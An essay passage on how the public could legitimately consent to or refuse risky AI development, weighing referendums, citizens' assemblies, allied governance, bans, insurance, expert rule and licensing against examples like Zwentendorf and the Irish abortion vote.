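In 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to open its first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. Opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes, and the station never opened. The public can therefore refuse a technology even after its owners have spent heavily to build it. However, the chancellor had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

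A referendum on AI would need a narrower question than whether people want AI. Obsolete asks whether any public would vote for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. That question would at least concern a particular danger. When British voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016, the ballot didn't specify what should replace membership, and politicians spent years arguing about what the public had agreed to.

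Before Ireland voted on its constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. They recommended changing the ban, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in the referendum. The assembly had time to learn about the subject but no authority over other citizens, while the referendum let the whole electorate make a binding decision. A similar assembly on AI could draft the question and publish its reasons before everyone else voted. Without a binding vote or law afterwards, it would have no more power than the consultations AI companies have already held.

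**Joint governance by democracies.** In a CBS interview in September 2026, Amodei said he worried that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, although he was unsure about handing over the technology. Whether this would let people refuse depends on the voting rule. In the coalition of democracies he describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each country keeps full authority over its own affairs, so Germany could advise the United States against a launch but not stop it.

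If every member had a veto, one government could block all the others. The European Union often avoids this by requiring a law to have the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. An AI coalition could use the same rule, but it would still leave out most of the world. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, roughly 14% of the world's population. Adding India would raise the share to about a third.

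**An allied public-private project.** Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together with companies. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than leaving them to large technology companies or a single state. Elected governments would take part from the start, so they could stop a dangerous run before it began.

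Under public ownership, officials would be judging their own project. The US government ran the Manhattan Project with Britain and Canada as partners, but few legislators in any of the three countries knew what it was for. Public ownership would count as asking the public only if legislatures could examine the project and cut off its funding.

In October 2025, researchers, public figures and members of the public signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The first condition addresses the complaint that AI companies' decisions are dangerous, and the second addresses the complaint that nobody gave the companies the right to make them. If the public expressed no view, the ban would stay in place, whereas most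 other proposals require someone to notice a danger and act before the developer does.

The statement doesn't specify how to measure public support. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt development, potentially for decades, and put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Its drafters want to keep the number of parties small so the agreement can adapt quickly. But two governments might then decide for everyone when the danger had passed, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. A treaty could instead require the legislatures of many countries to approve any decision to lift the ban.

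US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, so the public could still change its mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. Those are reasons for voters to reject a ban, but they don't entitle a developer to decide for them.

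**Insurance and compensation.** A government could require developers to insure against the harm their models might cause. Suppose an insurer thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. It would charge at least $1 billion, and a developer who expected to earn $600 million from the model would drop it. But if the insurer has only $50 billion, it would go bankrupt before paying the full damage, so it might charge as little as $500 million, and the developer would go ahead.

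An insurer would never have to pay for extinction. Insurers can also refuse coverage for their own commercial reasons, without asking the people exposed to the risk. Insurance is more useful for compensating victims of risks that a legislature has already approved. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI regulation should not protect companies from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety.

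### Should experts decide instead?

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this objection in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called rule by an expert minority guardianship, after the guardians in Plato's ideal city. Nuclear strategy seemed the best case for guardianship, because it is technical and secret, and a mistake could be irreversible. Dahl replied that decisions about nuclear strategy require moral judgment as well as technical knowledge, and that technical experts are no better at moral judgment than other people.

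Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control of it. People can let experts decide for them as long as they can take the power back. He thought Americans had in effect surrendered control over nuclear weapons without really choosing to.

Defenders of expert control can reply that facts and values are hard to separate. Voters might choose a one-in-a-million limit on the risk of extinction, but experts would still have to judge whether a model meets it. But risk estimates for AI differ so widely that someone first has to decide which experts to believe. A developer who makes that choice alone can pick the ones who favor a launch. Representatives could question experts from both sides in public, and replace the regulator if its estimates prove wrong.

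### Are existing institutions enough?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes demands that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that these demands don't meet any real need for legitimacy, and that new forms of participation duplicate existing institutions. They also take time and money, which can create injustices of their own. For example, a parent with two jobs is less likely to attend an evening consultation than a retired engineer. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that carry out public policy more democratic.

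His argument is convincing for most uses of AI. A bank doesn't need a citizens' assembly to choose its customer service software. But none of the five tests requires mass participation, and a regulator applying limits set by a legislature could pass most of them. Existing institutions still have to use their powers. A parliament that has never considered recursive self-improvement has not approved it, even if its elections are democratic. And no institution yet exists to handle a danger to the whole world, so a new one would not duplicate anything.

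### Slow legislatures and powerful governments

Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress may need several years to pass a law, and AI can change enormously in that time. On a podcast in February 2026, he said elected governments might one day have some say in Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are too slow.

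But a legislature can set rules in advance instead of examining every model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which automatically stop trading when prices move past limits the exchanges set earlier, while everyone was calm. Congress could decide now that no developer may let AI systems build their own successors without a license, and a regulator could apply the rule within weeks. Developers also partly control how much time there is. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety, and Amodei says that slowing down would give people more time for public debate.

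His company's lobbying makes the complaint about slow legislatures less persuasive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organization, says the only federal bill Anthropic had supported by the end of November would have overridden some state laws. It would also have let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

A better objection is that the government might abuse its power over licenses. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Abiri, Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before, and Anthropic sued. A government that could also withhold licenses would have another way to punish a developer for refusing.

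Regulators can have the power to stop a model without the power to demand its use. A law could require them to put any refusal of a license in writing, base it only on specified dangers, and allow an appeal to a court. Amodei's proposal would limit the government to the four dangers he names, and it calls for protection against political favoritism. An allied public-private project would be harder to restrain, because the governments that approved a system would also control it. Abiri sees the Pentagon dispute as a reason for more public control, arguing that the military's use of AI to choose bombing targets shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

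### Votes that bind other people

After Austria refused to open Zwentendorf, its neighbors kept running reactors near its borders. Likewise, if one country refused to build superintelligence, another might build it anyway. Neither of the two leading countries seemed eager to slow down when Amodei proposed it in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, though, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI.

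It is still more legitimate for one country to refuse a global risk than to permit one. If Americans vote against a launch, they protect Brazilians from it and expose them to no new risk, although Brazilians may lose some benefits. A vote in favor endangers Brazilians, who had no say in it. A national law can therefore forbid a global risk without foreigners' agreement, but it can't authorize one for them. That would require something like B's parliament approving A's reactor, repeated in every country.

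Even a worldwide vote could let a majority endanger a minority. In Östhammar, seven council members voted against the repository, and a resident who agreed with them could at least move away, but nobody could move away from a superintelligent system. But everyone who voted to risk extinction would also risk their own life, so the majority would have the reason for caution that Kant wanted voters to have.

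Voters have less reason to be careful with dangers that fall on other people. Suppose deploying AI would make 60% of voters $1,000 a year richer and put the other 40% out of work. The 60% could approve it without giving up anything. Requiring a two-thirds majority would block this proposal, but wouldn't help if only a quarter of voters stood to lose their jobs. People in a minority that small need rights a court can enforce, or compensation that the law guarantees before the vote.
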